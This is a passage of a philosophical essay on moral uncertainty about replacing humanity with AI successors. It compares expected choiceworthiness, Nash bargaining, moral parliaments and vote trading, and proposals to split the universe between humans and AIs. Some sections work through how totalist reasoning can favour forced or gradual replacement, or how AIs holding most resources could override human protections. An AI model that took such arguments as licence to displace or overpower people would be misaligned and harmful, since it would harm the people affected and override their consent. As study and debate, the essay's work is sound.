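The Nash rule gives the same answer whether a totalist counts the future in lives or on a scale from 0 to 1. A totalist could reasonably object to this. If 10³⁸ lives a century depend on whether AIs replace humanity, the question seems to matter more under totalism than under a theory that counts only the eight billion people alive today.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that a complaint like this could mean two things. The first is that the gap between two futures is larger on totalism than on another theory. These cross-theory stakes make sense only if the theories share a scale. The second is that replacement matters far more than a typical decision by totalism's own standards, and stands out less by the standards of other theories. These within-theory stakes need no common scale. A deontologist can be sure that killing people matters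 much more than who owns a distant galaxy, without knowing how to convert either into a totalist's units.

### Totalism on a common scale

Expected choiceworthiness uses cross-theory stakes, so anyone who relies on it has to decide how large totalism's numbers are. With c again standing for the size of totalism's stakes relative to the other theories', the illustrative scores and credences give these averages:

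| | Weighted average | c = 1 | c = 100 | c = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shared | 0.396c + 0.5575 | 0.954 | 40.16 | 3,960.6 |
| Gradual replacement | 0.3996c + 0.445 | 0.845 | 40.41 | 3,996.4 |
| Forced replacement | 0.4c | 0.4 | 40 | 4,000 |

Gradual replacement overtakes the shared future when c reaches about 31, but replacement by force doesn't win until c reaches about 1,113. The second threshold is much higher because force is better than gradual replacement by only a thousandth of the totalist's range, so that range has to be enormous before the difference outweighs everybody's deaths.

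These thresholds depend on a guess that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people abandon gradual replacement halfway. If the chance were one in a hundred, gradual replacement would never win, and force would overtake the shared future at a c of about 139.

To estimate c, we need something that two theories value equally. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, describe a natural choice for totalism and a person-affecting view. Both theories value welfare and disagree only about whose welfare counts, so we can give a year of happy life for someone alive today the same value in both. If eight billion people each lose 40 years, the loss is about four billion lifetimes of 80 years. One century of a settled supercluster contains 10³⁸ lives, so c is about 2.5 × 10²⁸ even if we ignore every later century.

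At that value of c, any credence in totalism above about 3 × 10⁻²⁶ is enough for the average to select forced replacement. The average copies the totalist's ranking, whatever else the person believes. If the totalist worries that a war could destroy everything, and so ranks gradual replacement above force, the average selects gradual replacement, which is less horrifying but still determined entirely by totalism.

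Choosing a less generous exchange rate does not avoid this in general. Even if a future life counted for only 10⁻²⁰ of a present one, c would still be 250 million. Greaves and Ord show that as the possible population grows, the stakes grow in proportion on totalism but stay the same on a person-affecting view that counts only people who already exist. With any fixed exchange rate and any credence in totalism above zero, a large enough population therefore makes the average agree with totalism.

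They reach this result for three kinds of choice: adding one happy person to a large population, accepting a risk of extinction to help people now alive, and making sacrifices to settle other planets. They think expected value is a very plausible approach to moral uncertainty, but they have some sympathy with readers who think the result refutes it.

### Theories with infinite stakes

Greaves and Ord compare only theories about which outcomes are better. Deontology is harder to put on the same scale, because some deontologists hold that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Doug, who could save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost sure that he should, but has a small credence in a view on which lying is absolutely wrong. If lying scores minus infinity on that view, its average score is also minus infinity, however small his credence,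 so by that measure he should not lie.

If an absolute ban on killing gives forced replacement an infinitely negative score, any credence in that ban blocks forced replacement, whatever the value of c. But a person who allows one infinite score has no good reason to exclude others, such as one from a theory on which leaving the galaxies empty is infinitely wrong. With infinite scores on both sides, the average is undefined, so the method recommends nothing.

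MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating absolutist theories as rankings of options, with no measure of how much better one option is than another, or choosing a scale on which Doug's lie has an ordinary finite value and lives count for infinitely little by comparison. They admit that this scale seems less natural than one on which the theories agree about the value of a life.

Their main response is that infinite stakes also cause trouble when people are uncertain about ordinary facts, so whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, seriously doubts this and argues that expected choiceworthiness is less plausible than rival methods that avoid the problem.

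### Fanaticism and the cost of avoiding it

Critics object that an average this sensitive to the size of the future is fanatical. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, defines fanaticism as the view that, for any sure gain, a tiny chance of a large enough gain is better. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example is Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. Because about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, she still spends nearly all her time and money on trying to reduce their suffering. Someone who is almost sure that AIs feel nothing could reason the same way and conclude that AIs should have the galaxies.

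It is fanatical to let totalism decide on a credence of 10⁻²⁵, but not on a credence of 40%, since 40% is not a tiny probability. Anyone who objects to the verdict at 40% is objecting to ignoring the other 60%, or to killing people.

Avoiding fanaticism also has drawbacks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that on your deathbed you have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange looks like a good deal because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. But after 50,000 exchanges, your chance of getting any extra years is less than one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

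Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of ranking such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. It can be reckless, so that you should make the whole sequence of trades. It can be timid, so that at some point you are allowed to refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or it can be intransitive, so that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

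Wilkinson (2020) goes further in *In defence of fanaticism*, comparing saving one life for certain with a lottery that will probably do worse but has a tiny chance of creating trillions of blissful lives. According to *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, anyone who rejects the lottery no matter how large the prize must discount large amounts of value by more than their lower probability justifies, so the ranking of two gambles depends on their scale. *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes Christian Tarsney's middle position, in which a person's preferences between such gambles are incomplete. This avoids both extremes but would give little guidance to someone who has to choose.

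The simplest form of timidity puts an upper limit on how much value lives can add. One attraction of this view is that a human civilisation spread over many galaxies might already be near the limit, so a totalist who accepted a limit would have little reason to want AIs instead. But doubling an already huge number of happy lives would then hardly be worth any risk. Beckstead and Thomas add that what happened in remote parts of space and time could change what we ought to do now.

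Recklessness also has strange results. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible and must choose between building an excellent finite utopia and researching how to get infinite value. With a few further assumptions, reckless descendants would put nearly everything into the research, however many times it failed. A reckless totalist who replaced humanity for the sake of happy AIs might therefore end up with very few of them.

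Being almost sure that a timid theory is right doesn't help with expected choiceworthiness either. Suppose that every theory you find at all plausible ranks gambles by expected value on its own scale, that you rank gambles by expected value too, and that you prefer A to B whenever A is better on some of those theories and at least as good on the rest. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that your scale is a weighted sum of the theories' scales:

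u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Because every weight α is positive, the sum has no upper limit on value if even one of the theories has none, so you must be reckless. This proof doesn't require an exchange rate between the theories.

The Nash rule avoids this result because it doesn't rank gambles by expected value on any single scale. A theory with 1% credence can still determine the outcome if the disagreement point is bad enough, so the rule doesn't fully prevent fanaticism. But the size of the future can't cause this by itself.

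### Giving every theory the same range

Rescaling each theory's scores to run from 0 to 1 sets c at 1, and the shared future wins again. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed this rule as a principle of fairness among moral theories, comparing it to giving every voter one vote regardless of how strongly they feel.

MacAskill and colleagues discuss two objections from Andrew Sepielli. The first is that the rule is arbitrary, because we could equalise other things, such as the distance from the average option to the best one. Amartya Sen made a similar objection to an equivalent rule for comparing people's welfare. The second is that rescaling for each decision makes every decision equally important. Totalism would get as much influence in a decision about whether AIs could have one asteroid as in a decision about who gets the galaxies.

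Rescaling over all conceivable options, instead of only those on offer, would remove the second objection, but it is impossible for totalism because we can always imagine a world with more happy people. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to rescale for each decision, using the variance of the scores instead of the range. They defend rescaling only when there is no fact about how the theories compare, in which case it can't misrepresent the stakes.

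They illustrate the difficulty by comparing totalism with the average view, on which an outcome's quality depends on average welfare. If we assume the stakes are equal for both views in a world with one person, totalism dominates nearly every practical decision about population, but if we assume they are equal in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view dominates. Either choice favors one view, so giving both equal influence looks like a reasonable default.

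Baker rejects this default. Suppose you have 50% credence that doing one thing is extremely important and 50% credence that you should do another, but only in a very weak sense of "should". Doing the first seems obviously right, but equal ranges make the two options equally good. This is a good objection if the difference in importance is real. A deontologist who thinks it barely matters whether AIs get distant galaxies should have little influence over whether they do.

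The default is also sensitive to small doubts. Suppose someone is 99% sure that totalism deserves a c of 1 but gives a 1% chance to 2.5 × 10²⁸. If they average over the two scales, c is still about 2.5 × 10²⁶, and totalism determines the decision again. MacAskill and colleagues recommend splitting credence between scales in Doug's case, where it produces a sensible answer. If the same advice is applied to replacement, rescaling protects the shared future only for someone who is almost certain that the larger scale is wrong.

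### One decision or two

Measuring stakes within each theory avoids the dispute about exchange rates, but the effect depends on which decisions a person considers together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show this with the example of Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend a fixed sum on reducing extinction risk or on helping homeless people. She divides her credence equally between totalism and a common-sense morality. Each theory gives one decision high stakes and the other low stakes.

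The question of replacement splits in a similar way. One decision is whether AIs get most of the resources, and the other is whether the authorities may carry out their plans without people's agreement. Totalists care enormously about the first and would slightly prefer not to wait for anyone's agreement. Deontologists care enormously about agreement and would slightly prefer that humans keep the resources. With Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's numbers, and totalism's score first in each pair, the options are:

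| | Without agreement | With agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AIs get most resources | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Humans keep most resources | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

Suppose a person has 50% credence in each theory and uses the Nash rule, taking each theory's worst score as the disagreement point. If they settle each decision separately, the theories disagree about which of its two options is better, so the solution is a fair coin flip. There is then a 50% chance that the authorities are allowed to override people, and each theory's expected score is 0.

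If the person settles both decisions together, the Nash bargaining solution gives AIs most of the resources with people's agreement, and each theory gets 9. The Nash product is 19, compared with 10 for the pair of coin flips. This outcome is chosen with certainty at any credence in totalism between 5% and 95%.

It closely resembles the shared future, which also gives AIs nearly everything and protects the people who remain. The list of four futures combines the two decisions from the start, but someone who began by asking only whether AIs should get most of the resources would get a lottery instead.

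Settling decisions together requires us to say which decisions belong together. Suppose a government with 50% credence in totalism and 50% in a person-affecting view can choose only between human-only and gradual replacement. It must also decide whether to spend its budget on healthcare or on research that will help distant generations. On totalism, the choice about replacement is worth 1 and the budget 0.01, while on the person-affecting view they are worth 0.2 and 0.5. If the decisions are settled separately, each is a coin flip. If they are settled together, the Nash solution is gradual replacement for certain, and living people get healthcare. By the scores, that is a good bargain for the person-affecting delegates, but it's alarming that a budget dispute can decide whether humanity continues.

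Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the fundamental answer comes from considering all of a person's decisions at once, but think nobody could do that in practice. Any smaller set of decisions is arbitrary, so a usable method should give roughly the same verdict for many different sets. The Nash rule doesn't, and they consider this a serious problem.

They add that expected choiceworthiness doesn't have a directly equivalent problem, provided that every theory treats the decisions as independent. This is true on a fixed scale. If we take the scores in the table at face value, totalism has 19 points at stake on resources and deontology has 1, and the figures are reversed for agreement. With equal credences, the option with the highest average score gives AIs the resources and requires agreement, whether we settle the decisions together or separately.

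The problem returns with equal ranges if we rescale the scores for each decision. Suppose credence is 40% in totalism and 60% in deontology. If we rescale for each decision separately, both go the deontologists' way because deontology has more credence, and humans keep most of the resources. If we rescale over both decisions together, giving AIs the resources with people's agreement averages 0.95, while the deontologists' favourite option averages 0.6. Someone who switches from the Nash rule to equal ranges because of this problem still has to decide what to rescale over.

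### Trading votes

Delegates in the moral parliament can reach the same compromise by trading votes. Suppose totalists and deontologists have 50 seats each and the parliament considers two motions, one giving AIs most of the resources and the other requiring people's agreement. Without a trade, each motion has a 50% chance of passing and each party's expected payoff is 0. If the totalists vote for the agreement requirement in return for the deontologists' votes on the resources motion, both motions are certain to pass and each party gets 9.

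Bostrom's original proposal relied on trades like this, and they work only if the delegates keep their promises. If the totalists break theirs and vote against the requirement, they raise their own expected score from 9 to 9.5 and lower the deontologists' from 9 to −0.5. The trade also depends on the order of the votes. If the parliament has already voted to require agreement, the deontologists have nothing left to gain from the totalists on that issue and no reason to give up the galaxies.

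### Selling votes in a small universe

In 2014, the computer engineer Wei Dai extended vote trading to trades between possible universes. Physicists once thought that the universe might support unlimited computation, but when Dai wrote, the best estimate was a limit of roughly 10¹²⁰ operations. He argued that before anyone knew about this limit, totalist delegates would have traded their votes in small universes for votes in much larger ones.

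His example has two people who think there is a 50% chance that the universe can support only 10¹²⁰ operations and a 50% chance that it can support at least an unimaginably larger number. Tom is a total utilitarian and Eve is an egoist. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe turns out to be small, and that she will give him $100,000 if it turns out to be large. Tom is happy to risk ten times what he could win because he thinks a dollar could do so much more good in the large universe.

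Delegates could make the same deal. Since we seem to live in the small universe, the totalists would have traded away their votes here, and delegates who care little about filling the galaxies would be in charge.

This would change the verdict on replacement. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be large or small, and replacement matters M times as much to totalists if it is large, while its size doesn't change the stakes for the other two theories. With all four futures available, the illustrative credences and a disagreement point of 0, the Nash solution for any M above about 18 is a shared future if the universe is large and a human-only future if it is small. Someone who made that deal and then learned the universe was small would have to choose the human-only future, despite 40% credence in totalism.

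Despite the argument, Dai still cared about the resources of a universe limited to 10¹²⁰ operations, and he became more sceptical of the parliament. But he thought that banning such trades was also a problem, because a person might then choose an option that is worse than another on some of their theories and no better on any.

This defence is weaker than it looks, because it applies only before the person knows the size of the universe. Once they know that it's small, keeping the deal is worse for the totalists and better for everyone else, so the theories no longer all support the same option. Few people were using a moral parliament when the size of the universe was an open question, so to stay bound, most would have to accept that they should keep a deal they would have made but never did.

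One commenter on the argument said that a parliament that decides one issue at a time will miss useful trades, while one that settles everything at once can't easily respond when a person's credences change. The best fix might be to bargain over policies that cover every way the credences could change, but that would be even harder in practice. Another commenter doubted that people could keep such deals. Someone who learned that the universe was vast might be psychologically unable to make huge sacrifices for years, and if one side can't keep its promise, the other isn't bound by the deal.

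A third commenter thought that the universe was almost certainly infinite. Others replied that its accelerating expansion puts most of what we can see permanently out of reach, so the resources available to us are finite. But anyone who still thinks the supply might be much larger can't be sure that the totalists have traded away their votes. They have to act before finding out how large it is, and the totalists will care almost entirely about the case in which it is vast.

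In a later version of the idea, delegates trade over people instead of universes. Before knowing how influential a person will be, they might agree to let deontologists control the person's decisions if the person is ordinary, and totalists if the person is powerful. This could suit both sides, because deontologists care whether each person behaves well and most people are ordinary, while totalists care about effects on the world, which come mostly from a few people. But the heads of AI companies and governments, who have the most power to replace everyone else, would then act as totalists. The deontological delegates would be foolish to accept the trade unless it excluded decisions like replacement.

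In a later essay, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai concedes that a total utilitarian might reject the original argument and looks for stakes larger than our universe can provide. For example, if our universe is a simulation inside a much richer one, our descendants might escape into it or influence what happens there. Attempting this would raise difficult philosophical questions that no experiment could settle, and a mistake could waste far more than the galaxies are worth. Dai therefore wants advanced AIs to be good enough at philosophy to correct their users' errors. A totalist who agreed would have a strong reason not to hurry replacement, because even happy and numerous successors could lose nearly everything that mattered if they were bad at philosophy.

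## Dividing the future between humans and AI

The shared future has won most of the calculations so far because totalism loses very little if humans keep 1% of everything, and the other two theories lose little if AI gets the rest. Several writers on AI have proposed much the same idea without using a voting or bargaining model.

### A galaxy for humans

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered building an AI that would work out what morality requires and do it. If the AI concluded that the right act is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, it might turn the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains aren't the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably die. Bostrom was inclined to set aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals and let the AI convert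 everything else, about a hundred billion galaxies. He thought someone could choose this while still giving morality great weight.

Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disagrees. The two plans differ only in what happens to the Milky Way, so in his view the other galaxies are irrelevant to the choice. Perhaps 10²⁴ beings would live well in the reserve, where 10⁴⁵ could have lived even more happily. He compares dismissing the loss as a small fraction of the total to excusing a murder because more than seven billion people are still alive. Haggstrom shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve and denies only that it is compatible with taking morality seriously.

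His objection is strong against someone certain that utilitarianism is true, which is the case Bostrom was discussing. Someone with 40% credence in it can have moral reasons for keeping the galaxy. But the dispute about fractions remains. One galaxy in a hundred billion is 10⁻¹¹ of the totalist's range, which hardly matters on a scale from 0 to 1. But if a future life counts as much as a present one, the same galaxy is worth about 10¹⁷ times everything at stake for people now alive, and maximizing expected choiceworthiness would mean converting it too.

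Shulman and Bostrom compare three options: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. They estimate that the third option is about 99.99% as good as the best option for a total utilitarian. From an ordinary human point of view, they estimate that it is at least 90% as good as the best option, because digital minds would make the economy so much richer. They would therefore accept a lower chance of either of the first two options in exchange for a higher chance of the third.

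A commenter on *why i am not a successionist* suggests dividing the universe by distance. "Mundane Mandy", who wants her friends and family to flourish in their biological bodies, gets everything within a billion light years. "Galaxy-brain Gavin", who is impartial and doesn't care what minds are made of, gets the rest. Another commenter thinks we can reach only about 10 billion light years out. If galaxies are spread evenly through space, Mandy's region would hold about a thousandth of the reachable galaxies.

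According to *Stratified Utopia*, this division works because mundane values concern particular people and places and can be satisfied by human-scale quantities, whereas for exotic values more is always better and location doesn't matter. The essay describes a future arranged in shells around the Earth. The innermost is our world without factory farming or extreme poverty, and the outermost might hold minds that we wouldn't recognise, or no minds at all. Firewalls would stop the outer shells from influencing the inner ones.

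The essay argues for dividing space rather than time between humans and AI. If humans had the whole universe for a million years and then had to hand it over, somebody would eventually convert their descendants into hedonium. Gradual replacement has the same problem, since it also divides time, and very unevenly.

### Giving each theory its own budget

Another way to compromise between moral theories is to treat them as property owners. In Plant's version, you divide your money and time among your theories in proportion to your credence in each. You spend each share as its theory recommends, but any two theories can make a contract if both do better than they would by spending separately.

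Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a banker who plans to donate most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours future generations. If each theory owns a share of her money proportional to her credence in it, and the theories have nothing to trade, she splits her donations 60/40, as many people would choose to do anyway.

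One reason to distrust this intuition is that people also split money when they shouldn't. Lloyd reports that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths into stocks. He replies that his intuition about moral uncertainty survives reflection much better than any intuition about splitting money.

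Kaczmarek and colleagues, including Plant and Lloyd, combine the property idea with Nash's formula. They use the formula, without the exponents, to choose among possible contracts. Credence affects only the size of each theory's budget, which the theory spends on its own if bargaining fails. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's Nash rule, credence is an exponent and the theories have no budgets.

The two methods often agree. If both of the banker's theories value every extra dollar equally, the Nash rule accepts the 60/40 split, as it did for James. The methods can differ when one theory is easier to satisfy. Suppose the health theory scores a share of the money by its square root, so that a quarter of the money is half as good as all of it. The Nash rule gives health only 43% if the baseline is each theory's worst score, and about 50% if the baseline is the lottery. If the theories were treated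 as owners, health would still get 60%.

### What the theories could trade

Giving each theory a share of the resources leads to the shared future only if the theories have something to trade. *Stratified Utopia* describes a small model in which human-centred values give nearby resources 100 times the weight of distant ones, and impersonal values do the reverse. If the human-centred side starts with 60% of each kind of resource and the totalists, who hold the impersonal values, start with 40%, they score 60.6 and 40.4 out of a possible 101. If they trade so that humans get everything nearby and AIs get everything distant, both sides score 100. Nash's formula also selects this division.

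Totalists can trade away 40% of the nearby resources only if they first own them, and that includes 40% of the Earth. The human-centred delegates are then giving up galaxies to get back land where people already live, and a deontologist would deny that the totalists ever had a right to that land. If the division covers only unclaimed space, the human-centred side already has what it badly wants, and the totalists have almost nothing to offer for its 60% of the galaxies.

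A human-centred theory might be indifferent to those galaxies. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which George can save a child by giving up the money for his dream car. Utilitarianism requires the donation, while common-sense morality accepts either choice. They say that George may donate everything or only the utilitarian share. Likewise, the method would let a person whose human-centred theories are indifferent to distant galaxies give them all to AIs or keep 60% for humans.

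The trade also works only if the Earth and the galaxies are part of the same bargain. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that a decision should include every plan the person deciding can choose now. Almost anyone can consider "humans keep what is near and AIs take what is far" as one plan, so their suggestion is a reasonable answer, in this case, to the worry that settling questions separately changes the result.

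Some things lose their value when divided. In one thought experiment, floodwater threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Using all the available bricks to block either shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others. Blocking neither saves six giraffes and 12 canaries, while dividing the bricks between the shafts kills every animal. Peter Singer's utilitarianism, which gives the animals equal weight here, would save the canaries. A view on which a canary counts for a quarter of a giraffe would save the giraffes. A coin toss between these options has an expected score of 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither shaft scores 18 and 9, so supporters of both views would sign a contract to do that. Sharing a planet without any agreement could be like dividing the bricks for humans and AIs, if it led to a war that nobody survived.

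Individuals can apply the same rule to their donations. Someone with 40% credence in totalism might give 40% to groups that want AI successors and 60% to groups that oppose them, but much of the money would cancel out, like Jane's spending on fertility and contraception. Both sides would do better to spend all of it on preventing a catastrophe that leaves neither humans nor happy AIs. Plant notes that such a deal may fail if the budgets are very unequal. An agent bargaining for a theory with £1,000 might prefer to ignore an opponent with £1.

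### How large a share

In the four futures, the human share was fixed at 1%. If the share can vary, the Nash rule gives a share that depends mostly on how quickly human-centred values are satisfied as the share grows.

Let x be the share of resources that humans keep, and treat the person-affecting view and deontology as one human-centred view with 60% credence. Totalism scores 1 − x. If the human-centred view also counts every bit of resources equally, it scores x, and the formula is

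N = (1 − x)^0.4 × x^0.6.

This is highest at x = 0.6, so humans get 60%.

Now suppose a small share is nearly enough. A simple way to represent this is to score a share x as x/(x + 0.001). Humans are then half satisfied with 0.1% of resources and 91% satisfied with 1%. Setting the derivative of the logarithm of N to zero gives

0.6 × 0.001 / (x(x + 0.001)) = 0.4 / (1 − x),

which simplifies to 0.4x² + 0.001x − 0.0006 = 0. The positive solution is x = 0.0375, so humans get 3.75%. Totalism scores 0.9625 and the human-centred view scores 0.974. At 60%, the human-centred view would have scored 0.998, but totalism only 0.4.

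| Credence in totalism | Human share if both views count every bit equally | Human share if a little is nearly enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 26.9% |
| 10% | 90% | 9.0% |
| 20% | 80% | 6.1% |
| 40% | 60% | 3.75% |
| 80% | 20% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.27% |

Halving the credence in totalism from 40% to 20% raises the human share only from 3.75% to about 6.1%. The share in the last column grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the odds against totalism, so people who disagree a lot about totalism could still agree that humans should get a few per cent.

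The 0.001 is a guess, and it affects the result about as much as the credence does. If humans needed 1% of resources to be half satisfied, they would get 11%, and if they needed 0.01%, they would get 1.2%. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that 0.01% of resources is at least 90% as good for humans as having everything, which implies that humans are even easier to satisfy. Under the same formula, humans would then get at most about 0.4%, which is still up to 40 times the share in their example.

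People who are hard to satisfy get much more, so human negotiators would have a motive to exaggerate their appetite. Their appetite might also grow, which gives totalists a reason to hope for an early deal. Forethought notes that if the bargaining happened now, many people could get most of what they want from goods they soon have enough of. Once they were very rich, they might want every additional galaxy as much as the one before. If a tenth of the human-centred score depended on the total amount humans own, and the rest came from the formula above, humans would get 4.1%. If half did, they would get 21%.

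### Several rules, one budget

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a Moral Parliament Tool that lets people compare rules like these. Its developers were Arvo Muñoz Morán and Derek Shiller, the philosopher who defended replacement. The original version divides money among philanthropic causes, such as malaria charities and AI safety organisations.

The tool's user first lists values people disagree on, such as how much a chicken's welfare counts beside a human's. For each project, the user estimates how large its benefits are and how they divide among those values. Each worldview assigns weights to the same values, and the tool multiplies benefits by weights to score each project under that worldview. The user then gives each worldview a number of delegates and chooses a rule for reaching a decision. The rules include approval and ranked-choice voting, Nash bargaining,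 the proportional "moral marketplace", expected choiceworthiness, "my favourite theory" and maximin, which picks the option whose lowest score is highest.

Rethink Priorities also offers ready-made parliaments for health care, global health charities, farmed animals and the growth of effective altruism. None covers the replacement of humanity, though users can enter new projects and worldviews in a spreadsheet. Users supply the estimates, so the tool can show how much a verdict depends on a rule or an assumption, but not whether AIs have welfare.

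The division example can be worked out by hand. This table shows the share that humans keep under five of these rules, with 40% credence in totalism and every theory's scores on the same scale.

| Rule | Both views count every bit equally | A little is nearly enough for humans |
|---|---|---|
| My favourite theory | 100% | 100% |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 100% | 3.8% |
| Nash bargaining | 60% | 3.75% |
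| Maximin | 50% | 3.1% |
| Proportional division without trade | 60% | 60% |

If a small share of the future is nearly enough to satisfy a theory, the three rules that compromise between scores divide the future almost identically. Proportional division gives humans 16 times as much as those rules do because it doesn't reduce a theory's share for being easy to satisfy. "My favourite theory" gives humans everything because the example counts the person-affecting view and deontology as one theory. It would give humans nothing if the example counted them separately.

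### People who care what happens everywhere

Giving humans and AI separate regions of the universe may not satisfy people who care what happens in every region. In the discussion of *why i am not a successionist*, a commenter argues that a region full of vegans can't make up for factory farms somewhere else. People also disagree about how to treat artificial minds, and more space worsens that disagreement by making room for more such minds. The human reserve could also cause offence. Another commenter worries that most people might come to see having an unenhanced child as a form of abuse.

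In the comments on *Stratified Utopia*, its author replies that people who care about suffering everywhere usually also care about its scale, so they would care much more about the distant galaxies than about the Earth. But the author has no good answer for a view that counts the whole future as a failure if any suffering remains on Earth, and admits there is no way to divide a holy site that two religions both want.

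These conflicts are a smaller problem for the three illustrative theories. Totalism counts welfare everywhere, but a small human reserve would reduce the total only slightly. A deontologist might object if AIs mistreated one another in a distant galaxy. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that any compromise should include measures against creating extremely bad lives, even if they somewhat disadvantage humans. Totalists also want to prevent such lives, so they should accept this condition.

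It wouldn't satisfy someone who sees every galaxy that humans don't inhabit as a loss, however happy the AIs there are. If the entire 60% credence in human-centred views went to that view, the calculation that counts every bit equally would apply, and humans would get 60%.

Such a person might still gain from a deal if the same galaxies could satisfy both sides, for example if the minds there were very happy and also continued human art, memory and friendship. But according to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), if two parties have equal resources and each always wants more, such a deal can at most double what they get. With a 60/40 division in its favour, the human-centred side could improve its score by at most two-thirds, even if one kind of future satisfied both sides completely. Forethought also thinks that two very specific ideals are unlikely to overlap so well.

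Much larger gains are possible when many people share a value that each holds weakly. In Forethought's example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each person values simulations of themselves 1,000 times as much as happy civilisations and doesn't value simulations of anyone else. Acting alone, each would fill their galaxy with copies of themselves. If they all switched to happy civilisations, each would get a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain. A partition that left human-centred people to spend their shares individually could therefore leave them worse off by their own standards. Each would do best if everyone else switched and they didn't, so Forethought expects them to need something like a government that can collect taxes.

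### Promises to the weaker side

Once AIs hold at least 96% of all resources, humans can't enforce an agreement by themselves, and they could be harmed even without malice. Shulman and Bostrom describe a world where digital minds can copy themselves quickly and have the same claim to a universal basic income as people. An equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead tried to give everyone equal benefits, it would buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. If everyone had a vote, digital minds would have an enormous majority and could change the rules on property.

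Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to keep the arrangement and would design their successors to want the same. This raises the question of whether people may design minds that will consent to it. Most of us would object to parents who engineered their children's preferences. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer can't avoid giving an AI some preferences, and that a digital mind could hold this preference without the inner conflict we might expect in a child.

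They also think limits on digital reproduction could be fair, since societies would restrict human reproduction too if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They compare protecting humans with protecting other minorities that cost a lot to support, including disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. The comparison supports the claim that the arrangement is permissible, but it gives less reassurance that the arrangement would last, because white rhinos depend on human goodwill and few are left.

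Forethought is more hopeful about enforcement, because superintelligent AI might make contracts that nobody can break. According to *Stratified Utopia*, a region of space may be easier to defend than to conquer, but agreements made today may not bind whoever exists in the far future. The essay puts the chance that the division would last at 30%, the lowest of its four estimates. The others are 75% that resources go to whoever values them most, 50% that both kinds of values have comparable influence, and 45% that the two still call for different things. Together, the four estimates give about a 5% chance that the stratified future happens.

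Giving humans a larger share doesn't make up for a weak guarantee. Suppose the guarantee holds with probability s, whatever share humans get, and its failure is as bad for the human-centred view as forced replacement. Then N is multiplied by s^0.6 for every division, so the best share for humans is still 3.75%. If the only alternative is the human-only future, the Nash rule selects the division for certain when s is above about 62%. Below that, it gives the human-only future some chance, which is about 44% at s = 30%.

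### People who refuse

One reply to the offer to Mandy was that it isn't a fair trade, because people like her don't want to risk everything they care about to give Gavin a small chance of his utopia. That objection could be right even if the shared future is the best compromise among one person's moral theories, because the people who would have to live with the result take no part in that imaginary bargain.

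Someone can use a moral parliament to decide what to support, then vote for a shared future or argue for it in public, but the parliament's result doesn't authorise a company to impose one. Shulman and Bostrom note that many deontological theories treat giving away your own possessions as admirable but not required, and forbid redistributing other people's. Nobody owns the distant galaxies yet, so giving those away may not take anything from anyone. But creating successors powerful enough to settle them puts everybody at risk, including the people who said no. The deontologist's score of 0.95 for the shared future assumes that most people agree to it, and should be much lower if a few developers go ahead without asking.

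A totalist might reply that refusing won't keep things as they are, because others will build successors anyway. That is a reason to negotiate, and humans are in the best position to do so before the AIs exist. Shulman and Bostrom consider theories that base fair shares on bargaining power, under which humans could claim a great deal today. But they warn that this comes close to "might makes right", and the same theories would give humans almost nothing once the AIs were stronger.

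## Rights that a delegate will not trade

In the calculations so far, the deontological delegate gives forced replacement the worst possible score and then bargains like the other delegates. Many deontologists would say that this misunderstands their view, because if people have a right not to be killed, the delegate should not trade it away for any offer.

### What a score between 0 and 1 assumes

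Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's Nash model requires each theory to rank gambles by expected score, and they admit that not every theory does. The model also requires each theory's scores for the available options to be bounded, so no option can be infinitely bad.

The score of 0.7 for gradual replacement implies that a deontologist would be as happy with it as with a gamble that has a 30% chance of forced replacement and a 70% chance of the human-only future. Hardly any deontologist would accept a 30% chance of mass killing to avoid a fall in births. If the most they would accept is 0.03%, the score should be 0.9997. No score is right for those who would refuse at any odds, because any score below 1 implies a gamble they would take, and a score of 1 implies that gradual replacement is as good as the human-only future.

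Kant ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but MacAskill and colleagues think it makes no sense in his ethics to ask which of the two gaps is larger.

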